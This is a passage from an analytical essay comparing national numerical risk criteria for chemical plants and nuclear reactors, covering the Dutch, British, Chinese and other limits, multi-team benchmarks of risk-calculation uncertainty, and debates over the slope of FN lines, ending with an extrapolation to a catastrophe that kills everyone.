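A resident of the hamlet may therefore bear 33 times the risk of someone in a larger settlement. This conflicts with the principle behind the Dutch ceiling, although Dutch law also relaxes its limit for scattered houses. The Danish agency argues that a separate criterion for societal risk already covers places where many people gather. China also has such a criterion, so the size of a settlement counts twice. The practical defence is that a uniform limit of 0.3 in a million would keep new plants away from nearly every farmhouse, in a country with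 many villages and the world's largest chemical industry.

The 2011 ceilings did not distinguish between new and existing plants. For a school beside an existing plant, the 2018 ceiling is ten times the 2011 one, so the newer standard is not always stricter.

For societal risk, the standard again uses two boundaries on an FN graph to set three bands. According to Swords and Liang, the operator must act immediately if any part of a plant's curve enters the unacceptable band. The 2011 rules had the same bands, on a graph for accidents with up to 1,000 deaths. Those rules cited the British ALARP principle, and operators were to weigh the costs and benefits of measures in the middle band.

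Swords and Liang report that China's 2018 standard also drew on foreign work, referring to Ireland's land-use planning guidance and to a Danish review of criteria in Denmark and the EU. That review compares Dutch, British, French, German and Flemish practice, among others. Like China's, the Flemish limits are stricter where the neighbours are more vulnerable, falling from 1 in 100,000 per year at the edge of the site to 1 in a million for residential areas and 1 in ten million for schools and hospitals. Britain uses the same figure as China, 0.3 in a million, for the outer boundary of its planning zones around chemical sites, but the British figure is the chance of receiving a dangerous dose rather than of dying.

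A companion standard from 2019 explains how to calculate the risks and includes tables of leak frequencies and ignition probabilities. Swords and Liang liken it to the Dutch Purple Book. For explosives, however, it works more like the German method. The analyst assumes that the largest quantity that could explode at once does explode, and calculates the distance at which the blast falls to a fixed value.

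Enforcement has changed too. In 2019 one province closed nine chemical parks and 579 chemical companies. Because this happened during a national campaign to reform the industry, it shows that officials are willing to act against dangerous sites, but not how often they apply the numerical limits.

### Reactors with and without a number

China's risk figures for reactors are close to those of many other countries. Gordon and colleagues list its objectives for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year at existing plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. The objectives for large releases of radioactive material are ten times lower in each case. South Korea and Romania have the same core damage objectives, and the one for existing plants equals the American benchmark. All of these are objectives rather than limits.

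The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria for reactor risk, though operators there may still calculate it. Swedish operators have to define and justify their own criteria, and those for core damage range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The new American rule similarly lets applicants propose a measure of risk, but the NRC has to approve it.

Germany takes the same approach to reactors as to chemical sites, but countries don't always treat different industries alike. Belgium's regulator has set no numerical risk criterion for reactors, while Flanders, the country's northern region, has some of the strictest numerical limits in Europe for chemical plants.

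## Whether equal numbers require equal safety

Flanders, Britain and the Netherlands all use 1 in a million per year as a dividing line for homes near chemical plants. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency counted this as agreement among the European countries it reviewed. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the British and Dutch rules and concluded that numerically identical criteria do not necessarily mean the same thing, because each country wrote its criteria in its own historical, legal and political setting. Ale was surprised to find that the resulting land use and levels of risk were still very similar.

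Agreeing on a number would settle little for states if the first conclusion matters more, and may be unnecessary if the second does.

### One store, several verdicts

The hypothetical chlorine store creates a risk of 5 in a million per year at the nearest house. Systems with numerical criteria for individual risk treat this risk very differently.

| System | Number, per year | The store | Verdict |
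|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, new store | Limit of 1 in a million | 5 times the limit | No permit |
| Britain | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 | A twentieth of the boundary | May run once no reasonable improvement remains |
| Hong Kong | Cap of 1 in 100,000 | Half the cap | May run once no reasonable improvement remains |
| China, new store beside a town | Limit of 0.3 in a million | 17 times the limit | No permit |
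| China, existing store beside a town | Limit of 3 in a million | 1.7 times the limit | Must cut its risk by two-fifths |
| United States, chemical store | None | Not applicable | No federal verdict on the risk |
| United States, if it were a reactor | Goal of 0.5 in a million, averaged over a mile | 10 times the goal at one house | None from this house alone |

The reactor goal applies to average risk, so it doesn't determine whether the risk at any one house is acceptable. Suppose 20 people live within a mile of a reactor. One of them, at the nearest house, faces a risk of 5 in a million, and the other 19 each face a risk of 0.25 in a million. The average is 0.49 in a million, so the reactor meets the goal. Even if the reactor missed the goal, NRC would not close it for that reason.

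The numbers for societal risk are further apart. At 50 deaths, the Dutch guide is 0.4 in a million per year and the British boundary is 200 in a million, 500 times as high. The store's risk is 20 times the Dutch guide at 200 deaths but far below the British boundary. However, exceeding the guide only obliges the authority to explain its decision.

### What "1 in a million" leaves unsaid

Most of those verdicts differ because the numbers differ. Ale's point is about cases where the number is the same, and the clearest example is in planning. HSE advises local councils on new buildings near hazardous sites, and draws three contours around each site, at risks of 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. The middle contour has the same number as the Dutch limit but little else in common with it.

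| | Dutch limit of 1 in a million | British planning contour of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Death | A "dangerous dose" or worse |
| Person | Someone who stays unprotected on the spot all year | A resident who is always in or near the house |
| Number of people | Irrelevant to the limit | Affects the advice |
| Plants | New plants, and existing ones by 2010 | New buildings near a plant, and new plants |
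| Risk counted | Calculated from standard failure rates | What remains after all reasonable precautions |
| Force | Law | Advice to the council |

According to *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, a 2001 paper by Carter, Hirst and other HSE staff, a dangerous dose would cause severe distress to everyone who received it, send a substantial fraction of them for medical attention and kill about 1 percent. Dividing the British figure in the first row by 100 would not give the risk of death, because the contour also counts much larger doses, and the right conversion depends on the accidents being considered.

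At the house nearest the chlorine store, all three accidents give an unprotected person at least a 10 percent chance of dying, so all three exceed the dangerous dose. Their frequencies add up to

20 + 5 + 0.5 = 25.5 in a million per year

which is about five times the risk of death. The house is therefore in HSE's inner zone, above 10 in a million, where HSE advises against anything except industrial and very small developments. So Britain would let the store run but advise against a new housing estate next to it.

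If the owner made all three accidents five times rarer, the risk of death at the house would fall to 1 in a million, which Dutch law permits. The chance of a dangerous dose would fall to 5.1 in a million, which is in HSE's middle zone, where the advice depends on how many people would live on the site. Carter and colleagues put the boundary of a significant development at about 30 houses on 1.2 hectares where the risk is 1 in a million. At 5.1 in a million, HSE would object to a smaller estate. A Dutch town could approve hundreds of houses on the same land, provided it accounted for the increase in societal risk. Britain would therefore be stricter in this case, even though its upper boundary is a hundred times the Dutch limit.

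### Whose risk, and where

The imagined person also affects the result. The Dutch one stands outdoors without shelter, while the British one is usually at home behind walls. If the resident is indoors 90 percent of the time, and people indoors are a tenth as likely to die from a toxic cloud, as the Dutch manual assumes, the original store's risk becomes

5 in a million × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.95 in a million

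The choice of person alone takes the store from five times the Dutch limit to just under it.

Countries also differ over which of a plant's neighbours their numerical limit fully protects. Most leave the plant's own workers to occupational safety law. Flanders and the Netherlands allow about ten times as much risk at neighbouring businesses as at homes. The Danish agency's reasons for this are that the same employees are not there around the clock, nobody sleeps there, and staff can follow emergency instructions. Several countries put farmhouses in the same class as businesses, even though farmers sleep there, which the agency explains by convenience rather than principle.

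HSE accounts for such differences by weighting the number of people in each proposed development. It doubles the number if they are children, elderly or otherwise sensitive, and divides it by four if they are workers. A school with 100 pupils therefore counts as much as a workplace with 800 staff. The Dutch limit is the same for a school as for an ordinary house.

### Old plants and new ones

The Dutch limit covers both new and existing plants, but until 2010 existing plants with a permit had to meet only an interim limit of 1 in 100,000. In 2005, an existing chlorine store with a risk of 5 in a million would have been legal in the Netherlands, but a new one with the same risk would not.

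British planning advice does not apply to existing buildings. The Danish agency thinks countries exempt existing situations mainly because permits are legally hard to change, and that the exemption does not imply that people near old plants ought to accept the risk. It argues that they should eventually get the same protection as everyone else, with deadlines for plants that need time to provide it.

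The duty to reduce risk applies to old British plants, but the cost test can give a different answer for them. A double-walled tank may add little to the price of a new store but be very expensive to install in an old one, so the law may require it only in the new store. Both stores can then meet the same standard of reasonableness while imposing different risks.

### Legal force, and what happens below the number

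Specialists also disagree about which numbers are legally binding. Berg (2008) lists both Britain and the Netherlands as countries that require reactor operators to show that they meet legally binding safety goals. But ONR's guidance does not oblige British operators to use its numerical targets.

HSE's planning numbers don't bind councils either. A council can approve a development that HSE advises against, although government guidance quoted by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency says it should not do so "without the most careful consideration". For decisions about chemical plants, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that societal concerns "often play a far greater role" than individual risk in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

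A legal limit helps residents only if they can find out their risk. *Risk-maps informing land-use planning processes* (Basta, Neuvel and colleagues, 2007) reports that Dutch provinces published maps of hazardous sites on the internet, with risk contours until the end of 2005. Openness then conflicted with European efforts to protect industrial sites from terrorists, and the contours were removed from the public maps. In Britain, HSE sent its maps to planning authorities but did not show them to the public. Dutch residents had the stronger right, but after 2005 they could not look up the contours on a public map either.

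The two systems also differ in what they require of an owner who already meets the number. Dutch law imposes a general duty to go further, but Jongejan found that owners are reluctant to. If an owner makes a plant safer, its 1-in-a-million contour shrinks, and the municipality can build houses closer to the plant. The new neighbours may then complain about noise and smoke. Municipalities lose valuable building land if they keep a wider safety zone than the law requires. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed to put a heat-resistant coating on its road tankers, which makes them less likely to burst in a fire. The contours around filling stations shrank, so some towns could choose between more safety and more building land without paying for either.

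In that situation, the limit stops risk from rising above 1 in a million but also tends to bring it back up to that level. British owners must take all reasonably practicable measures to reduce risk even after they meet the number, and HSE bases its planning advice on the risk that remains. But the population near British sites can grow too. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, explains that HSE's advice on a new development did not take account of the people already living nearby. Several modest estates built one after another could therefore pass where a single large one would not.

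HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths. Although it had called that level of risk intolerable, HSE responded first with more analysis, through a programme to bring societal risk into its planning advice.

### Whether practice converges anyway

Despite these differences, there are good reasons to believe Ale's finding that Britain and the Netherlands ended up with similar land use and levels of risk. In 2005 an existing chlorine store could have stayed open in either country. For new housing, HSE's planning zones were much stricter than its upper boundary of 1 in 10,000 suggests, because HSE used the dangerous dose.

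Both countries also tried to keep societal risk from rising. HSE (2025) describes its planning advice as a balance between not increasing the number of people at risk and recognising that Britain has limited land to build on. The Dutch have a similar "stand-still" principle, under which societal risk should not rise without a proper reason. According to Jongejan, this principle is often stricter in practice than the FN line.

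However, the finding describes 2005, when the Dutch were still phasing in their limit. After the 2010 deadline, Dutch law required the owner of an old store to bring the risk at the nearest house down to 1 in a million, while British law still had no such requirement. Similar results don't show that the two countries agreed about which risks are acceptable. *Better science does not make decisions easier* (Ale, 2014) concluded that forty years of progress in estimating risk had left decision makers better informed but had not removed the fundamental questions about acceptability.

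In a second case, Lenoble and colleagues compared the French and Dutch methods on an invented fuel depot and found considerable similarity between the results, although the methods differ significantly. The depot is probably an easier test than the chlorine store, because the heat of a fire falls off quickly with distance, while a chlorine cloud can drift a long way in one direction. The French method ignores the wind, and that omission matters more for chlorine.

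Studies that include more countries have found less convergence. *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe* (Christou, Gyenes and Struckl, 2011) describes a conference held in Lille after the Toulouse explosion. Participants found that countries were making different planning decisions because they used different scenarios, criteria, models and failure data. They thought it was too early for common risk criteria and recommended that countries first share scenarios and data. *Benchmark of European practices for land-use planning around Seveso establishments* (Salvi, Caillard and colleagues, 2022), a study for the authorities of Wallonia in southern Belgium, still reported similarities and differences.

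These findings are compatible with Ale's, because Britain and the Netherlands both assess risk quantitatively, which Basta and colleagues call the most remarkable similarity between them. If the owner of a chlorine store makes a leak ten times less likely, the safety zone can shrink in both countries. In Germany, the distance stays the same as long as the reference accident does. The shared method probably did more to bring British and Dutch practice together than the shared number, which in Britain refers to a dose that most people would survive.

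## Whether calculated risks are accurate enough to compare

A shared method helps two countries agree only if different analysts applying it to the same plant get answers that differ by less than the national limits do. Hong Kong's limit on individual risk is ten times the Dutch limit, and China's limit for a new plant beside a town is about a third of the Dutch one. If two competent teams' estimates for one plant differ by a factor of ten, the choice of team matters as much as the choice between the Dutch and Hong Kong limits.

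Defenders of numerical limits say a shared method of calculation at least puts all plants on one scale. Sceptics say the errors in the calculated risks are larger than the differences between the limits. European institutes have tested this by having several teams calculate the risk of the same plant.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) organised a benchmark around 1990 on an ammonia installation. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the consultancy Technica planned to run its program SAFETI both quickly, with default settings, and in detail. The Dutch environment ministry was to do the quick run independently, so that the organisers could separate differences between teams from differences between methods. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) write in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* that this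 exercise and its successor showed how uncertain each phase of a risk analysis is.

The successor, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that seven teams, including HSE and the French institute INERIS, analysed one real ammonia store. Six of them calculated frequencies for the same eleven accidents. The organisers then fixed the length of each pipe, the hours it was in use and the number of deliveries to remove some avoidable differences, and the teams calculated again.

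| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the pipe from the ship to the refrigerated tank | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads lorries | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a lorry's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

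Much of the first-round disagreement came from trivial causes. One team had assumed that the pipe from the ship was 10 metres long, and another had assumed 900. After the correction, the highest estimate was at most 100 times the lowest for seven of the eleven accidents, but the gap between the estimates for the lorry's tank grew.

The lorry's unloading arm shows why common inputs weren't enough. One team split the failure into four causes: a break in the arm, a lorry that moves off too early, a defective flange and a badly connected one. It found failure data only for the break, and its guesses for the other three made up most of its total. Without this team, the gap would have been a factor of 40. But lorries do sometimes drive off while still connected, so this team's outlying analysis may have been the most complete.

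The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 percent. In calm, stable weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill about 1 percent of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the refrigerated tank, they disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others that the outer concrete wall held, and one that 40 percent of the roof broke.

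For the rupture of a pressurised tank, estimates of the same distance ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. Leaving out frequencies, as Germany does, therefore avoids only part of the problem.

Experiments can at least test the models of gas clouds. HSE (2022) presented a comparison of more than twenty sets of model results with measured concentrations of ammonia. Some agreed well with the measurements, but overall the predictions varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. For chlorine, even a factor of three matters. In accident B at the invented store, the gas at the nearest house kills half the people exposed. By the probit formula, a third of that concentration would kill about 6 percent, and three times that concentration would kill about 93 percent.

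These differences affect the contours that planners use. Five ASSURANCE teams produced comparable contours for a risk of 1 in a million per year, with average distances from the plant of 820, 925, 1,150, 1,325 and 1,676 metres. If the contours were circles, a house 1,000 metres away would meet the Dutch limit according to two teams and exceed it according to the other three. One of those three put the contour for 10 in a million at 1,310 metres, so by its calculation the risk at the house would be more than ten times the limit.

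The conclusion about societal risk depended less on which team did the calculation. All the teams that calculated this risk found the plant above the Dutch line, because the organisers had deliberately placed a dense imaginary population close to the plant. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, the line allows ten deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. A calculation with a large error can still identify a plant that is far over a limit.

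Teams can't reliably judge how large their own errors are. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

### Agreement for different reasons

French and Dutch experts reached similar results for a hypothetical fuel depot, which seems to suggest that calculated risks can be compared. Lenoble and colleagues invented a depot with seven tanks of crude oil, petrol, jet fuel and heating oil. A pipeline fills the tanks, and road tankers collect fuel about 100 times a day. They placed a village of 214 people, a school, a few businesses and one isolated house around the depot. INERIS assessed it by a method that French rules allow, and RIVM used the prescribed Dutch method.

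| Accident at a tank | INERIS, per year | RIVM, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak into the walled basin around the tank | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sudden collapse | Left out, because the tank meets French rules on design and inspection | 5 in a million |
| Loss of the whole contents in ten minutes | Left out | 5 in a million |
| Explosion inside the tank | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Left out, because it adds little risk outside the site |

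The two institutes' figures for small leaks differed by a factor of 10 to 100. They also disagreed about explosions outside the tank. RIVM uses a ten-minute release to represent accidents such as overfilling, which caused the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot in England. For the crude oil tank, RIVM calculated that the blast could damage buildings 310 metres away in ordinary weather and 630 metres away in stable weather. INERIS expected the vapour from an overfilled tank to stay near the basin, where nothing would make it explode violently.

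In the Dutch calculation, over 95 percent of the risk at the northern corners of the site came from collapses and ten-minute releases, which the French calculation left out. Yet the zones in which the two countries would ban new homes almost coincided. Lenoble and colleagues found the match surprising and gave two reasons. The institutes treated pool fires, which matter most close to the site, in much the same way. Elsewhere the differences balanced out, because RIVM counted larger accidents while INERIS counted explosions inside the tanks and set stricter thresholds for harm.

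The match at this depot does not guarantee the same balance at another plant. A second comparison, *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011), also found that very different British, French, Dutch and Walloon methods gave similar safety distances, in this case for an invented store of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). RIVM adds that the distances are limits in France and the Netherlands but only advice in Britain and Belgium. The risks of fires and explosions may be easier to agree on than those of toxic clouds, since the wide spread in ASSURANCE concerned ammonia.

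### Reactor calculations and the record

Comparing teams' results can't show whether they are accurate, because teams can agree and still be wrong. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, observe that researchers have paid much less attention to the validity of these analyses, although many industries rely on them. Checking accuracy requires comparing calculated frequencies with actual accidents, which are rare. Power reactors offer one of the few chances to do this, because good records exist of how long they have run and which ones have melted down.

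Nuclear reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Cores melted in three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000. The American benchmark is one per 10,000 reactor-years, and the calculated frequency for individual plants is usually lower.

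The accident record looks worse than the calculations, but chance could explain some of the difference. If accidents happen independently, the probability of at least three is as follows.

| Average core damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

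Three accidents are unsurprising if the average frequency was 1 in 10,000, but would be very unlikely if it was 1 in 100,000, the usual objective for new reactors, though most of the reactors in the record are older. At 95 percent confidence, the record is consistent with any average from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. That is enough to rule out a very optimistic figure for all past reactors together, but not to confirm a particular figure within a factor of ten.

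The record is even less useful for checking the calculated risk of a single plant. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year has a 0.06 percent chance of core damage in 60 years. If the true frequency is a hundred times higher, the chance is still only about 6 percent. Either way, the reactor will probably retire without core damage, so the error would go unnoticed.

People also draw opposite lessons from the three accidents. Defenders of the calculations point out that Chernobyl had an unusual design and that its operators had switched off safety systems, so the accident is weak evidence about other reactors. They add that regulators and operators improved their plants after each accident, so the past accident rate overstates today's risk. Critics answer that a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima and that many risk assessments left out floods or treated them briefly.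 They distrust the calculations mainly because analysts omit such causes. Both arguments are sound, but three accidents are too few to show which effect is larger, and frontier AI has no comparable record.

### One program for everyone

For RIVM's *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), analysts assessed a hypothetical plant with five sets of tools then used in the Netherlands. According to Lenoble and colleagues, the results for both individual and societal risk differed by at least a factor of ten. The Dutch later prescribed a single program, SAFETI-NL.

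The program made consultants' results consistent with one another. If the Dutch limit is mainly a promise to treat all residents equally, that consistency is worth having even if every result is wrong by the same factor.

It did not make the results accurate, because the program relies on failure frequencies that have a weak basis. Lenoble and colleagues describe how the Dutch derived theirs for unpressurised tanks. They started with a frequency of 1 in a million per year for a large release from a pressure vessel and split it equally between a sudden rupture and a ten-minute release. They then multiplied both halves by ten, because unpressurised tanks are weaker, and multiplied the new total by ten again to get the frequency of small leaks. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) reviewed the history of the Dutch figures and proposed a way to update them, but five years later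 Lenoble and colleagues wrote that such attempts had had limited success.

Standard figures also give owners no credit for extra protection. In one set of past incidents, 7 of the 17 that resembled a ten-minute release began with an overfilled tank. An extra alarm and valve that worked nine times out of ten would therefore cut the frequency of such releases by

0.9 × 7/17 = 37 percent

But subtracting 37 percent from the standard frequency might be wrong. Many of the incidents involved flammable liquids, so the true frequency for a petrol tank before the subtraction is probably higher than the standard one.

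van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2014), in *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning*, tested the prescribed method on an LPG tank that bursts in a fire at a filling station. They found serious deficiencies and concluded that the method gives no reliable picture of how safe such sites are or how to make them safer, much as the Dutch advisory council had argued when it called the calculations a ritual.

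States that want a common limit would have to agree on the inputs to the risk calculation as well as the number. If Dutch failure frequencies are about ten times lower than those used elsewhere, as the advisory council found, a plant that just meets the limit of 1 in a million by the Dutch method could have a calculated risk of about 10 in a million with another country's frequencies. Christou and colleagues describe a European attempt to agree on the inputs first, through a database of accident scenarios and failure frequencies that draws partly on the Dutch Purple Book.

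Broad frequency classes, such as the French ones, are another way to allow for doubtful inputs, but estimates of the same event can still fall into different classes. Even after the ASSURANCE teams had adopted common assumptions, their six estimates for the ship's unloading arm fell into three French classes, two in each.

### Using the results only to rank options

Van Xanten and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute uses of a calculated risk. A relative use compares options, so many errors cancel out. If every failure frequency for the chlorine store is ten times too low, the calculated risk at the nearest house is 5 in a million per year when the true risk is 50. But a safety system that halves the frequency of every accident still halves the risk and is better than one that cuts it by a tenth.

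ASSURANCE gives this argument some support. In the first round, all six teams that calculated frequencies judged the rupture of a lorry's tank the least likely of the eleven accidents, and four of them judged the failure of the ship's unloading arm the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require. It put the lorry's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this approach counts safety barriers regardless of their strength. The teams therefore agreed on a ranking only where they shared a general approach.

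Errors cancel only when they affect all the options equally. An owner choosing between a stronger tank and a shorter pipe is comparing two frequencies, and one may be far less accurate than the other. A ranking also can't show whether the best option is safe enough, so it can't replace a legal limit.

It also can't replace the British cost test. The system that halves the risk at the chlorine store was worth £7,500, so with a gross-disproportion factor of two the owner could refuse to pay £50,000 for it. If accidents are ten times more frequent than estimated, the system is worth £75,000 and the owner has to buy it. However, British inspectors first check whether the owner follows good practice, which they can do without knowing how often a tank bursts. A poor estimate therefore matters less in Britain than in the Netherlands, where the calculated contour decides whether a house may stand.

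## How much rarer larger accidents must be

Even if Dutch and British analysts calculated the same frequencies for the chlorine store, they would judge its worst accident differently. The store's risk is twenty times the Dutch guide for accidents with 200 or more deaths, while by Britain's usual measure its societal risk is low enough to ignore. Most of the gap arises because the Dutch FN line is steeper. The British boundary is 100 times the Dutch guide at ten deaths and 10,000 times the guide at 1,000 deaths, and the ratio keeps growing as the number of deaths rises.

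### A square, a proportion and an average

Jonkman and colleagues explain that the Dutch guide falls with the square of the number of deaths because one accident with many deaths can shock a nation, while many small accidents pass almost unnoticed. Psychologists have found that dread of catastrophe strongly shapes how people see a risk.

The square also has a mathematical justification. TU Delft describes a proposal by a Dutch committee on flood defences to limit deaths across the whole country:

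E(N) + 3σ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year from an activity, and σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll swings from year to year. β is the policy factor, which is lower for risks that people don't choose. Suppose 1,000 sites could each have one accident that kills N people, with a yearly probability p. The standard deviation is then about N × √(1,000p). For rare disasters it is much larger than the expected toll, so the rule becomes roughly

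3 × N × √(1,000p) ≤ 100β

p ≤ (100β)² / (9,000 × N²)

With β = 0.03, this is 0.001 / N², the Dutch guide. N is squared because the rule limits how much the death toll varies as well as its average. But the match depends on β. TU Delft uses 0.01 for factories and LPG stations, which would make the guide nine times stricter. The derivation therefore supports the slope of the Dutch line better than its height.

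Britain published a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, and a point has no slope. In guidance for chemical inspectors, since withdrawn, HSE assumed a slope of −1, which gives

F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N

HSE explained that recent research had questioned the use of formulas that give large accidents extra weight. It preferred to judge a site by its expected deaths per year, with an upper boundary of about 0.075 and a lower one of about 0.0005. The chlorine store, at 0.0003, is below both. Even above the upper boundary, HSE's policy was not to force owners to reduce a risk that was purely societal.

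The United States considered giving large accidents extra weight and decided against it. According to the NRC's history, its expert committee proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths in 1980. If the coefficient is an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths. The committee also proposed limiting cancer deaths to ten for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which a large reactor generates in about fifteen months. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for the same output.

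The final policy kept the comparison with other power sources but put no number on it. The NRC based its numerical goals on an average person's risk, which does not depend on whether deaths happen one at a time or many at once, so the American goals have no FN line.

### Whether one disaster is worse than many accidents

The best reason for a steep slope is that large accidents do harm that a count of deaths leaves out. A town that loses 1,000 people may also lose its main employer and much of its housing. NRC (1998) cited Chernobyl as evidence that land contamination can have a major impact on society. If such harm grows faster than the number of deaths, giving large accidents extra weight roughly accounts for it.

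Another reason is trust. O'Donnell reports that people want more prevention when an accident seems to reveal future dangers, or when a company or the government may be to blame. A disaster at one chlorine store can make people doubt the safety of every other store.

Some officials treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate rule. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that a decision maker should first dismiss extremely remote possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied* (Schaerlaekens, 2025), written by a Flemish government employee, uses this ranking to defend Flanders' criterion, which rejects any site that could kill more than about 1,000 people, however unlikely the accident. Critics object that a company gets no credit for making such an accident rarer.

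The case against a steep slope rests on the view that a death matters equally in any accident. In the chlorine store, accidents A and C cause the same expected deaths, because C kills forty times as many people but is forty times rarer. If a regulator weights accidents by the square of their deaths, C counts forty times as much as A. The regulator would then value a valve that prevents one in forty C accidents as much as a valve that prevents every A accident, although the valve for A saves forty times as many lives.

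*F-N Criterion lines*, by the Swiss-based engineering consultant Høj, converts this weight into money, valuing one death at 7 million francs. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills 1,000 people costs 7 trillion francs instead of 7 billion. The world produces less than 100 trillion francs' worth of goods and services in a year, so indirect harm can hardly explain the difference. Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm directly.

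The evidence about public attitudes is mixed. O'Donnell describes a literature review that found little sign that people object to the number of deaths as such. The kind of accident, the dread it causes and who was to blame mattered more. A later study for HSE found some support for considering scale in decisions, but most opinion was against building it into the calculation. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* follows this approach, in that inspectors consider the possibility of many deaths at once when they judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. Both studies concern accidents from which the rest of the country can recover, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to a disaster that leaves nobody able to help.

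### Two bad sites that pass together

Another objection applies to FN lines of any slope. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that using such lines leads to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) shows the inconsistency with two systems and a line that permits accidents killing N or more people 1/N times per year. One system has an accident every ten years that kills ten people, and the other has one every century that kills 100, so each is exactly on the line. If a regulator assesses them as one system, the permitted frequency doubles to 2/N. The combined frequency of accidents killing ten or more people is 0.11 per year against a permitted 0.2, so the pair is at only 55 percent of its limit.

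If both accidents become 50 percent more frequent, each system exceeds its own limit, but together they have a frequency of 0.165 at ten deaths and still pass. Whether they pass depends on where the regulator draws the boundary around a site, although the danger is the same.

This happens because whether a site passes depends only on the point where its FN curve comes closest to the line. The curve for a site with one possible accident may touch the line at one point, while another site's curve may run along it from one death to 1,000. Both just pass, but Høj calculates that the second site has 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

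Evans and Verlander would instead choose the option with the lowest expected harm. This removes the inconsistency, because the expected harm of two sites is the sum of their separate expected harms. It does not settle the dispute over slope, because a regulator could still treat harm as rising faster than the number of deaths. The Dutch can also answer that their line only obliges an authority to explain its decision, so an odd verdict does less damage than it would under a legal limit.

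Engineers have become more critical of FN lines. Two structural engineering bodies held a workshop on risk criteria in Trondheim, Norway, in June 2023 (IABSE, *Task Group 1.6 Events*). In *Results of the different group discussions*, each of the five working groups advised against FN criteria, their misuse, or a numerical factor for risk aversion. The workshop papers included Evans and Høj's critique, so the groups did not reach this view independently. One group still accepted that large accidents can cost society more, and suggested spending more per life saved in those cases.

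Schaerlaekens and Derbaix (2022), in *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*, criticise the use of these criteria for new housing. A site's societal risk depends on everyone who lives nearby, so a small estate may fail only because earlier housing has already brought the risk to the limit. They also warn against applying a criterion designed for one activity to another. When the Dutch authorities applied their industrial line to Schiphol airport, the risk greatly exceeded it. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix conclude that the line was unsuitable for airports, not that Schiphol was unacceptable.

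### One accident that kills everyone

Extending the national rules to the death of all 8 billion people takes them much further from their purpose than Schiphol did. Their authors never intended it, but it shows how much depends on the slope. The Dutch guide gives

0.001 / (8 billion)² = 1.6 in 10²³ per year

and the British line gives

0.01 / 8 billion = 1.25 in 10¹² per year

Limits on individual risk lead to very different answers. If one event kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the event. The table shows the results, with one block for each factor of ten.

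| Rule | Highest yearly frequency | Rarity | Expected deaths per year at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper boundary, individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | ■■■■ | 800,000 |
| Dutch limit and British lower boundary, individual risk | 1 in a million | ■■■■■■ | 8,000 |
| American goal for prompt death, individual risk | 5 in ten million | ■■■■■■ | 4,000 |
| British line, societal risk | 1.25 in 10¹² | ■■■■■■■■■■■■ | 0.01 |
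| Dutch guide, societal risk | 1.6 in 10²³ | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | 1 in 8 trillion |

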